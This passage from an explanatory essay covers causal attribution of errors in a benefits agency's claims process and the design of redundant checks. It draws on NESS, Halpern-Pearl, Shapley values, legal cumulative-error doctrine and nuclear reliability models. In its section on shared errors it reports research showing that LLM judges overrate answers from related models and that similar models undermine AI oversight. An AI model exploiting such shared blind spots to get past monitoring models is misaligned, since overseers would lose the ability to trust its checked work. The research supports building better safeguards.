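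For the overpayment, the set contains the wrong payment order and both misses. Removing either miss would leave too little to cause the overpayment, so each miss is a cause. Under the agency's rules, one refusal is enough to refuse the claim. Each refusal is necessary to a set that contains only that refusal, so each is a cause even though neither passes the but-for test.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, objects that the NESS test does not define "sufficient". In one example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. The poisoned tea seems sufficient for her death, so the test seems to make Claire's poison a cause. Wright answers that the set of sufficient conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that it is then unclear what else the set must include, perhaps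 that she was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote.

An agency can define sufficiency more easily, because its rules specify how many approvals a claim needs. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, also argues that equations can make the test precise. The equations come from the work of Halpern and Judea Pearl on actual causation, which concerns what caused one particular event rather than what generally causes events of that kind. Let A and B be 1 if the first and second reviewers refuse the claim, and let R be 1 if the agency refuses it. Then:

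R = max(A, B)

For the overpayment, the maximum becomes a minimum, because the payment goes out only if both checkers miss the mistake.

In Halpern and Pearl's original definition, an error can be a cause if it would pass the but-for test under certain changes to the rest of the case. If the second reviewer had approved the claim, the first refusal would have decided it, so the first refusal counts as a cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) tightened this rule by letting the investigator hold other parts of the case only at their actual values. Because the second reviewer did refuse, changing the first refusal alone would not have changed the decision. The cause is therefore the pair of refusals, and each refusal is only part of it. This version supports correcting the refusals as a group and distinguishes them from the checkers' misses, each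 of which is still a cause by itself.

The revised definition also helps when one error prevents another. Suppose the first refusal closes the file before it reaches the second reviewer, who would have made the same mistake. If the agency corrected only the first refusal, the second reviewer would refuse the claim, and the first error would look harmless. Under Halpern's revision, the investigator may hold fixed the fact that the second reviewer never refused the claim, which makes the first refusal a cause. His example is two children who throw rocks at a bottle. The rock that hits first causes the bottle to break, even though the other would have broken it a moment later. To find out what a sound process would have decided, the agency also has to correct the mistake the second reviewer would have made.

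These answers depend on how the investigator describes the case. Suppose two mistakes add 15 and 13 points to a claimant's fraud score, and the agency refuses claims that score 14 or more. The larger mistake is a but-for cause. Halpern, who discusses a pollution case with the same numbers, shows that under the Halpern-Pearl definition the smaller mistake is a cause only if the larger one could have added, say, 4 points instead of 15. If the larger mistake could only have added 15 points or none, the smaller one was not a cause.

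Researchers have not agreed on one definition of actual causation. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) says that Pearl's work inspired dozens of variations, and adds twelve more before recommending one. An agency should therefore choose its definition before it investigates a case, so that it cannot pick whichever definition excuses it.

### Dividing responsibility between errors

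The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the result of a joint effort, gives each error a share. The investigator starts with every error corrected, puts the errors back one at a time, and notes how much each one changes the result. She repeats this for every possible order, and each error's share is the average of the changes it made.

Write v for the result with certain errors in place, where 1 means wrong and 0 means right. With two errors, the share of error A is:

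φ(A) = ½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

In the overpayment, one miss does no harm by itself, so v(A) and v(B) are both 0, while v(A and B) is 1. Error B's share is ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = ½. In the refused claim, one refusal is enough to block the claim, so v(A), v(B) and v(A and B) are all 1. Error B's share is ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½. Its share is therefore the same in both cases, and in each case the shares of A and B add up to the total effect of 1.

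Shah's Causal Agent Replay estimates these shares by re-running an AI agent's task many times. Shah tested the method on an artificial three-step process that fails only if two of the steps both go wrong. The method gave those two steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and the third a share of about 0. The unrounded shares added up to 0.909, compared with a true total of 0.91.

The true total is below 1 because the process can fail again when the agent repeats both steps. A total of 0.91 implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time, so both go wrong 9% of the time. Each step's exact share is then ½ (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ (1 − 0.30) = 0.455, close to Shah's estimates. His method for single steps overstated the total on the same process. The calculation works in this case, where the answer is known, but three steps are a much easier test than a real run with dozens.

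An error's Shapley share does not establish that correcting that error alone would have changed the result. Each error has a share of one half in both of the agency's cases. Correcting either one alone would have prevented the overpayment but would not have reversed the refusal of the claim. A share of one half also does not mean a 50% chance of a different decision, so a claimant cannot use it to satisfy a legal test that requires a particular chance.

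Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure that does separate the two cases. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the result depended on that cause alone. Each miss in the overpayment has degree 1, since nothing else has to change. Each refusal has degree ½, because the other reviewer would first have to approve. Unlike Shapley shares, these degrees need not add up to 1.

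| Method | Each miss in the overpayment | Each refusal of the valid claim |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting one error | Changes the result | Changes nothing |
| NESS test | Cause | Cause |
| Halpern's 2015 definition | Cause | Part of a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately from responsibility. A person's blame is the degree of responsibility she should have expected, given what she knew. Suppose a reviewer who wrongly refuses the claim thinks her colleague has a 90% chance of approving it. Her responsibility would be 1 if he approves and ½ if he also refuses, so her degree of blame is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × ½ = 0.95. His unexpected refusal therefore hardly excuses her. Halpern notes that a court may care more about what someone should have known than about what she actually believed.

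None of these numbers determines who should pay compensation. Two checkers may have equal Shapley shares, for example, even though the agency did not design one of them to catch the kind of mistake involved. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, insists on separating the factual question of whether conduct contributed to a harm from the question of how far legal responsibility for it should extend, and criticises the American "substantial factor" test for merging the two.

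### Flawed votes on a panel

On a panel that decides by majority, one flawed vote that doesn't influence the other members changes the result only if they are evenly split. Suppose one of three members misreads a payslip and votes to refuse a valid claim she would otherwise have approved. If the other two each approve independently with probability 0.8, the probability that they split, and so that her error changes the result, is 0.32.

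| Other two votes | Probability | Result with her flawed vote | Result with her vote corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | Granted | Granted |
| One approves, one refuses | 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 | Refused | Granted |
| Both refuse | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | Refused | Refused |

Before the vote, her mistake has a 32% chance of changing the result. On a five-member panel with the same approval rate, the other four would split evenly only about 15% of the time.

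Once the agency knows that the panel refused the claim, the probability that her mistake changed the result rises to 89%. The panel refuses in 36% of cases and her vote is decisive in 32%, so the probability is 0.32/0.36. If the agency recorded the individual votes, it doesn't need a probability. Her vote was decisive if the panel refused by two to one with her in the majority, but not if all three refused.

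The calculation assumes that the other members vote independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they will split less often, and one flawed vote will decide fewer cases. Counting votes also doesn't work if the members discussed the case first, which is why the US Supreme Court refused to rely on the count in *Williams v. Pennsylvania*.

When several votes are wrong, correcting one may not change the decision. If all three members misread the same payslip, they refuse the claim 3–0. Correcting any one vote still leaves a majority for refusal, so two must be corrected to reverse the result. Each vote has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and a Shapley share of 1/3. As the majority grows, each member's degree of responsibility falls. In Halpern's example of an election with 11 voters, each winning vote has a degree of 1 if the result is 6–5, but only 1/6 if it is 11–0. A reviewer on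 a large panel may therefore seem to bear little responsibility, even though the panel's mistakes together caused the claimant to lose her benefit.

### When courts add errors together

An appeals court may find several errors in a trial, each harmless by itself. Under the cumulative-error doctrine, many American courts then consider the errors together and order a new trial if their combined effect was prejudicial.

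The leading Supreme Court case on cumulative error is *Chambers v. Mississippi* (1973), although the Court did not use that term. Leon Chambers was on trial for murdering a police officer. Another man, Gable McDonald, had signed a confession and later withdrawn it. The trial judge did not let Chambers cross-examine McDonald as a hostile witness, and also excluded testimony from three friends who said that McDonald had confessed to them. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It did not decide whether the limit on cross-examination alone would have required reversal, because the two rulings together had denied Chambers a fair trial.

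In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the Court similarly held that when prosecutors wrongly withhold evidence, judges must assess the effect of all of it collectively, not item by item.

Courts refuse to add errors together in several situations. For example, a defendant cannot combine complaints that the court has rejected. In *United States v. Rivera* (1990), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that courts should assess the combined effect of actual errors only, not of every ruling that went against the defendant.

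Federal appeal courts disagree about whether to assess a defence lawyer's mistakes together. In *Fisher v. Angelone* (1998), the Fourth Circuit refused to combine mistakes that did not individually breach the Constitution. Under *Strickland*, a lawyer's mistake breaches the Constitution only if it was prejudicial, so this approach never counts mistakes that were prejudicial only in combination. Other federal appeal courts assess the mistakes together. The wording of *Strickland* supports them, because its test is what would have happened without the lawyer's "errors", in the plural.

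Federal courts reviewing state convictions can generally intervene only if a state court departed from law that the Supreme Court has clearly established, and they also disagree about whether the cumulative-error rule meets that standard. The Ninth Circuit reads *Chambers* as having established the rule, but the Sixth Circuit has held that the Supreme Court has not done so.

Refusing to combine errors can change the outcome of a case. Suppose three mistakes each reduced a claimant's chance of success by 20 percentage points, and the law requires more than a 50% chance of a different result. She fails if the court considers each mistake separately, but succeeds if their effects add up to 60 points. Courts have some reason for caution, since long trials often contain several minor slips, and a long list of errors may look more serious than it is. The effects of errors also don't always add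 up this simply, as the two refusals of the valid claim show. To judge their combined effect, a court has to compare the real decision with one in which none of the errors occurred.

### Experts who choose different steps

Investigators also disagree about which steps were errors. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently studied 289 logs of tasks that groups of AI agents had failed. They marked every step they thought had led to the failure, and gave a reason and a better action for each.

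All three experts agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them marked. Two experts agreed on 27.8%, and a single expert marked the other 56.1%. The experts disagreed partly because they had different ideas of a good strategy. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to solve the task by writing code.

The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so these figures do not show how often they would disagree if each had to choose only one. An expert who marked minor slips would also mark many steps that nobody else did. Still, the results are a reason to distrust collections of failures that give only one correct answer for each, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues. A diagnostic tool that chose the second refusal of the valid claim would be scored as wrong if the label named the first.

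In et al. blame this kind of labelling for language models' poor results in earlier tests. They asked models to diagnose each failure three times and ranked the steps by how often the models chose them. These rankings matched the experts' rankings much better than random ones did. But a ranking can earn partial credit where a single choice would be wrong, so the scoring may partly explain the better results.

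When investigators disagree about which error to blame, an agency can use the disagreement to decide what to test. It can ask each investigator to list every suspected error with a proposed correction, then try the corrections separately and together. A majority vote among the investigators could discard an error that mattered. For example, one investigator might blame the first refusal and another the second, when the agency needs to correct both.

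## Designing redundant checks that do not fail together

In the overpayment example, two automated checks missed the same mistake. An agency adds a second check to catch what the first one misses, so it needs to know the joint miss rate, which is the share of wrong proposals that every check misses. If two checks each miss 20% of wrong proposals and their misses are independent, the joint miss rate is 4% (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If they always miss the same proposals, the rate stays at 20% because the second check catches none of the mistakes the first one misses.

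### Why separate checks miss the same cases

Suppose half of the wrong drafts are easy to spot and half are hard. Each of two checks misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, or 20% overall. Neither check affects what the other does with a particular draft.

| Wrong drafts | Share of all wrong drafts | One check misses | Both checks miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 5% | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% |
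| Hard | 50% | 35% | 0.35 × 0.35 = 12.25% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 6.25% |

The joint miss rate is 6.25% instead of 4% because the wrong drafts that the first check misses are more likely to be hard. Of every 40 it misses, 35 are hard. The second check therefore misses 31.25% of these drafts, compared with 20% of all wrong drafts.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived this effect for programs that separate teams write for the same task. They write θ(x) for the difficulty of an input x, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

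P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term, 0.04 in the example, is the answer under independence. The second is the variance of the difficulty, 0.15² = 0.0225, which brings the total to 0.0625. A variance is never negative, so on average two checks of the same kind can't do better than independent ones. They do equally well only if every wrong draft is equally hard.

Assuming that checks fail independently can be much more misleading when they rarely fail. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example in which the average program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If programs failed independently, a pair would fail together on about 0.003% of inputs, but the true figure in the example is 0.37%, roughly 110 times higher. Nearly all the failures come from a few hard inputs, and a second program of the same kind is likely to fail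 on those too.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, and a covariance replaces the variance:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance between the two checks' miss rates can be negative. If the second check missed 35% of the drafts that are easy for the first and 5% of those that are hard for it, the joint miss rate would be 1.75%. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming such a pattern in a real application. A more modest aim is a second check whose miss rate doesn't depend on how hard a draft is for the first. If it misses 20% of both groups, the joint miss rate is back to 4%.

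A different check can still be a bad choice if it is much less accurate. One that misses 35% of both groups would bring the joint miss rate to 7%, which is worse than using two separately made checks of the first kind. The formulas don't require the checks to be programs, and Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends the models to failures in systems other than software.

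### Dependence between people

Human reviewers can also influence each other. Tetter, Gunter and Presley (2021), writing for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, define dependency as the impact of one human action's success or failure on later ones. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a method for nuclear power plants, has a formula for each of five levels of dependence. Each formula takes a person's probability of failing a task when nothing else affects it and gives the probability of failing that task after the previous one has failed.

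| Level of dependence | Probability of a second miss after a first | If N = 0.2 | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 20% | 4% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 31.4% | 6.3% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 60% | 12% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% |

Moderate dependence between the checks gives almost the same joint miss rate as the example with easy and hard drafts, where the checks did not influence each other. The joint miss rate alone therefore doesn't show why two checks fail together.

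The analyst has to judge which level of dependence applies. THERP illustrates this with a man who checks the arithmetic in his own tax return. If he adds up a column in the same order as before, dependence is high. If he adds it in the opposite order, dependence is low, but he may still misread the same badly written digit. After a day's break he will probably have forgotten the sums, so he can treat the second calculation as independent. A break helps much less if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction, because he is likely to read it the same way again.

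THERP's dependence levels rest on expert judgement, and Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, object that the levels do not cover the range of dependence consistently. The gap between levels is clearest for rare errors. If two reviewers each miss 1% of wrong drafts, their joint miss rate is 0.01% with zero dependence and about 0.06% with low dependence, with no level in between.

Several checks can also fail together because they share a weakness, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In one of THERP's worked examples, a technician uses the same test equipment to calibrate three safety settings. He has a 1% chance of setting up the equipment wrongly, in which case he will adjust the first setting incorrectly to match it. When the second also seems to need adjusting, he has a 90% chance of becoming suspicious and finding his mistake. Otherwise he will adjust the second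 and third as well. All three settings end up wrong with probability 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If the three errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, the probability would be one in a million.

The benefits agency has a similar weakness if both of its checks take the claimant's salary from the same database. One wrong entry will cause both to fail, however carefully each compares the draft with the record.

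### Evidence that checks share errors

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the researchers ran 27 versions of the same program on 1,000,000 test cases. They found overwhelming evidence that the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

The redundant versions were still useful. The researchers calculated that the average group of three versions, deciding by vote, would be about ten times as reliable as the average single version. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so an organisation can't rely on the average when it chooses a particular set of checks. In another experiment, by Anderson and colleagues, a second version masked about 70% of the failures the first would have caused alone.

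Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% at random.

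Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). If an agency replaces both of its checkers with better models, each may therefore miss fewer errors, but the errors they still miss may be more alike.

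These agreement rates measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. They matter when an agency has two models answer separately and sends disagreements to a person. If both models are wrong on 6.25% of claims and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those claims, 3.75% of all claims will have a wrong answer and no disagreement to trigger a review. When the only possible answers are "grant" and "refuse", two wrong answers always match, so comparing them reveals none of the joint errors.

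Kim and colleagues also tested language models as judges of other models' answers. The judges systematically overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company or family. A judge marks a wrong answer as right if it makes the same mistake itself. An agency that measures its drafting model's errors by asking a related model to grade the drafts will probably undercount them.

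*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared errors are probably not the only reason the vote did worse, because it also gave weaker models as much weight as the best one. But if 15 models were each right only 75% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

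*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identifies 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in an earlier test got wrong. Sometimes all 37 chose the same wrong answer. A few of these may be mistakes in the answer key, since a wrong key would also cause every model to be marked wrong. An agency testing its own checks should review such cases by hand before counting them as misses.

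People who work with an automated aid can come to share its errors. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, showed 20 readers 60 sets of breast images with a computer's prompts. Thirty of the sets contained cancer, and the computer's output was wrong for an unusually large share of these. Another 19 readers saw the same images without prompts. The readers with prompts found fewer cancers on average, and the difference was greatest for cancers that the computer had failed to prompt correctly. Some of the difference may come from the readers themselves, since the two groups were different people, but the study suggests that an aid that misses a cancer can make its reader more likely to miss it too.

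Hospitals often have a second nurse check a dose before a patient receives it. Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed the research and found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2021), a study of a children's hospital, suggests one reason. Where the rules required a double check, only about 1% of doses received an independent one. In more than 90%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the expected dose. These results are therefore weak evidence about independent double-checking.

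### Choosing when a flag stops a decision

The agency also has to decide how many flags it takes to stop a draft. Suppose two checks err independently, and each misses 20% of wrong drafts and raises false alarms on 5% of correct ones. If either check can stop a draft, both must miss a wrong draft for it to pass, so the miss rate is 0.2² = 4%, while the chance that at least one flags a correct draft is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. If the agency stops a draft only when both checks flag it, the miss rate is 1 − 0.8² = 36% and the false-alarm rate is 0.05² = 0.25%.

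| Rule | Misses if independent | Misses with easy and hard drafts | False alarms if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Stop if either of two checks flags the draft | 4% | 6.25% | 9.75% |
| Stop only if both checks flag the draft | 36% | 33.75% | 0.25% |
| Stop if at least two of three checks flag the draft | 10.4% | 14.45% | 0.73% |

When the same drafts are hard for both checks, the checks tend to miss the same drafts and catch the same ones. This makes the rule that needs only one flag work worse, but the rule that requires two flags work slightly better, because the agency is more likely to get both flags on the same draft.

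Whether to stop a draft on any flag or require two flags depends mainly on how much harm each kind of error does. With 800 wrong and 9,200 correct drafts and independent checks, stopping on any flag would give 32 misses and 897 false alarms, while requiring two would give 288 misses and 23 false alarms. Stopping on any flag would catch 256 more wrong drafts but raise 874 more false alarms, about 3.4 for each additional wrong draft caught. It is the better rule if a miss does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a false alarm.

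Littlewood and colleagues describe a nuclear protection system in which either of two separate channels can shut down the reactor. An unnecessary shutdown is expensive, but failing to shut down in an emergency could be catastrophic. At the benefits agency, a false alarm is fairly harmless if it only holds a draft until someone reviews it. If a flag automatically reversed the decision, the agency would have a better reason to require two flags.

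Some processes correct an error only if two checks both flag it, even though no one chose that rule. In the original claims example, a wrong draft is corrected only if the checker flags it and the reviewer then changes it, so 55% of wrong drafts get through. If either step could stop a draft and their misses were independent, 0.4 × 0.25 = 10% would get through. But the reviewer would have to read all 10,000 drafts instead of 940, and she might miss more of the wrong ones with so much more to read.

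A majority vote also discards useful disagreements. In the test on Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Counting votes doesn't show when a minority is right, but a person who investigated every disagreement would have had a chance to correct almost all of the errors. That person might also have had to review many questions that the majority had answered correctly.

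### Making the checks differ

Checks that use different information can catch mistakes that even the most careful review of a single document would miss. If an employer put the wrong salary on a payslip, two reviewers who read that payslip will probably both miss the error. The agency could base one check on the claimant's documents and the other on tax records. Aircraft designers follow the same principle when they install instruments that measure speed or altitude by different physical methods. Littlewood and colleagues warn that different inputs do not guarantee independent processing. For example, both of the agency's checks could still apply the same mistaken rule about part-time work.

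Using models from different companies reduces agreement on wrong answers only modestly. In Kim and colleagues' larger set of models, sharing a company raised the rate at which two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. Two models of average accuracy with neither in common would still choose the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions both got wrong. Company names can also be a misleading guide to independence. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

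If an agency can't get a second model, it can vary the input to the one it has, for instance by presenting a claim's documents in a different order. Littlewood and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ammann and Knight retried failed programs with slightly altered inputs. The chance of failing again ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the fault. Varying the input might help if the model misread a digit, but it is unlikely to help if the model misunderstood the rule.

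People can differ in their training too. The agency could pair a reviewer who knows employment law with one who knows housing costs. Two reviewers who find different drafts difficult may both miss the same error less often than the two reviewers with the highest individual scores. If an agency wants five checks but has only three methods, it is best under Littlewood and Miller's model to spread the checks as evenly as possible, 2–2–1 rather than 3–1–1, provided that any one check can stop a draft and the methods are otherwise equally good. Littlewood and colleagues note that with majority voting, more diversity can make the result worse.

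A reviewer who records her verdict before she sees the AI system's answer can't copy its mistake. This is the main argument for the practice, and the experiment with breast images supports it. The agency should also hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second. If the verdicts differ, a third person can decide, or the reviewer can change her mind and record why. This process takes much longer than approving a draft, so the agency may want to reserve it for claims where a mistake would do serious harm.

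Separation can also prevent useful conversations. Boeing decided against separately written software versions on its 777 aircraft because it would have had to restrict communication between software and system engineers. Boeing relied on that communication to find mistakes in the requirements. Similarly, reviewers who aren't allowed to discuss cases can't discover that they have all misunderstood the same rule. The agency can let them discuss rules in general, and individual claims after both verdicts are recorded.

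Rotating inspectors can help because people get used to faults they see repeatedly. THERP assumes that an inspector who walks round a plant without a checklist has a 90% chance of overlooking an abnormal display on the first day. If the same person returns every day, that chance rises to 95% on the second day and keeps rising. Over 30 daily inspections, he has only about a 20% chance of noticing the display. If five inspectors take turns, the calculated chance that at least one of them notices it is 92%.

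These figures are assumptions, and the 92% also assumes that the five inspectors miss things independently. They may all overlook the display if it is in a dark corner. But the same reasoning applies to a reviewer who sees a claimant's wrong salary every time the claim comes up for renewal. Rotating pairs of reviewers also helps, since colleagues who know and trust each other may check each other's work less carefully.

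Finally, each flag needs a named person who must act on it by a set time, and a deputy for when that person is away. Agents in failed runs often had evidence of an error but did not act on it, and a team can also ignore an alert sent to all its members. The draft should stay on hold until the person responsible has recorded what they checked and changed. Naming that person in advance is also easier than dividing responsibility after several checks have missed the same error.

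### When a second check makes people less careful

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) argues that adding guards can make a nuclear facility less secure. Besides the risk of common-cause failures, he points out that people may do less when they know others are doing the same job, and that an organisation may take more risks because it believes its extra protection makes it safe.

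Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 20% of wrong drafts. The agency adds a second reviewer, and each then relies on the other so much that she misses 45%. Even if their misses are independent, about 20% of wrong drafts will get past both of them (0.45² ≈ 0.20), so the agency pays for two reviews and catches no more errors than before. If both reviewers also find the same drafts hard, the agency will catch fewer errors than it did with one reviewer.

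Sagan argues that reviewers can slack off this much, but he doesn't establish that they usually will. The hospital study supports his argument only indirectly. Where the rules required a double check, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors. Where nurses chose to double-check without being required to, errors were less common. Those nurses may simply be more careful, but people may also be more likely to do a check badly when they do it only because the rules require it.

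The agency can reduce the temptation by measuring each reviewer's own miss rate, counting the errors she misses even if a colleague catches them. It could also send only a random share of drafts to a second reviewer and not tell the first which ones, so that she has to treat each draft as if nobody else will look at it. If her miss rate rises after the agency introduces a second check, the agency should include that increase when it calculates the check's benefit.

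The other risk Sagan describes comes from managers. If they believe that two checks make wrong decisions very rare, they may raise reviewers' daily targets or let the AI system handle more difficult claims. They should first measure the joint miss rate, because multiplying the two separate miss rates may make the process look much safer than it is.

### Testing the checks together

The agency can measure the joint miss rate by counting how many seeded errors get past every check. The test has five steps:

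1. Choose the wrong drafts, including hard ones, and have someone confirm the right answer to each.
2. Send every seeded draft through both checks under normal working conditions. Neither check should see the other's verdict unless it does so in ordinary work.
3. Record whether both checks caught the error, only the first did, only the second did, or neither did.
4. Divide the number that both missed by the total number of seeded errors.
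5. Withdraw the seeded drafts before they affect a claimant.

It takes about 650 seeded errors to tell a joint miss rate of 4% from one of 6.3%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The calculation is:

n = [1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96) + 0.84 × √(0.063 × 0.937)]² / (0.063 − 0.04)² ≈ 650

With 650 seeded errors, the agency would expect 26 joint misses at the lower rate and about 41 at the higher one. With only 100, it would expect about four or six, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

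If the first check is automated, the agency can run all 650 drafts through the checker and give the reviewer only those it misses, because a draft that the checker catches can't be a joint miss. If the checker misses 20%, she would read about 130. Hiding those at a rate of one seeded draft in every 50 would take a queue of 6,500 drafts, instead of 32,500 for the full set.

If the agency only wants to know whether the two checks fail independently, not how they compare with a fixed target of 4%, it can multiply the two miss rates it measured on the same drafts and compare the product with the joint miss rate. About 400 seeded errors are enough if each check misses around 20%, because the comparison accounts for how many errors each check happened to miss. But the reviewer has to read all the seeded drafts.

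The mix of drafts affects the result far more than small differences in sample size. In the example with easy and hard drafts, a test using only easy drafts would give a joint miss rate of 0.25%, while one using only hard drafts would give 12.25%. The agency should therefore match the mix to its real errors as closely as it can, and report each type of mistake separately.

Separate results for easy and hard drafts also help explain why the checks fail together. If 325 of the seeded drafts were easy and 325 were hard, about 40 of the 41 joint misses would come from the hard group. Within each group, the joint miss rate would be close to the product of the two checks' miss rates. This pattern suggests that the same drafts are hard for both checks, so the agency should look for a second check that misses fewer of the hard drafts. If the joint miss rate is well above the product even within a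 group, the checks may be influencing each other or using the same faulty record, or the group may still contain a mix of easier and harder drafts.

Claims of very low joint miss rates require much larger tests. To be 99% confident that both checks together miss no more than one wrong draft in 1,000, the agency would need about 4,600 seeded errors with no joint misses. For one in 10,000, it would need about 46,000. Littlewood and colleagues report that engineers completed a test of that size for the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. Few agencies could run such a large test with human reviewers, so agencies should not claim such low rates for those reviewers.

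The agency should repeat the test whenever it changes a model, a data source or the way it assigns reviewers. A new model may miss fewer drafts by itself and still leave the joint miss rate unchanged, if the other check was already catching the additional drafts it catches.
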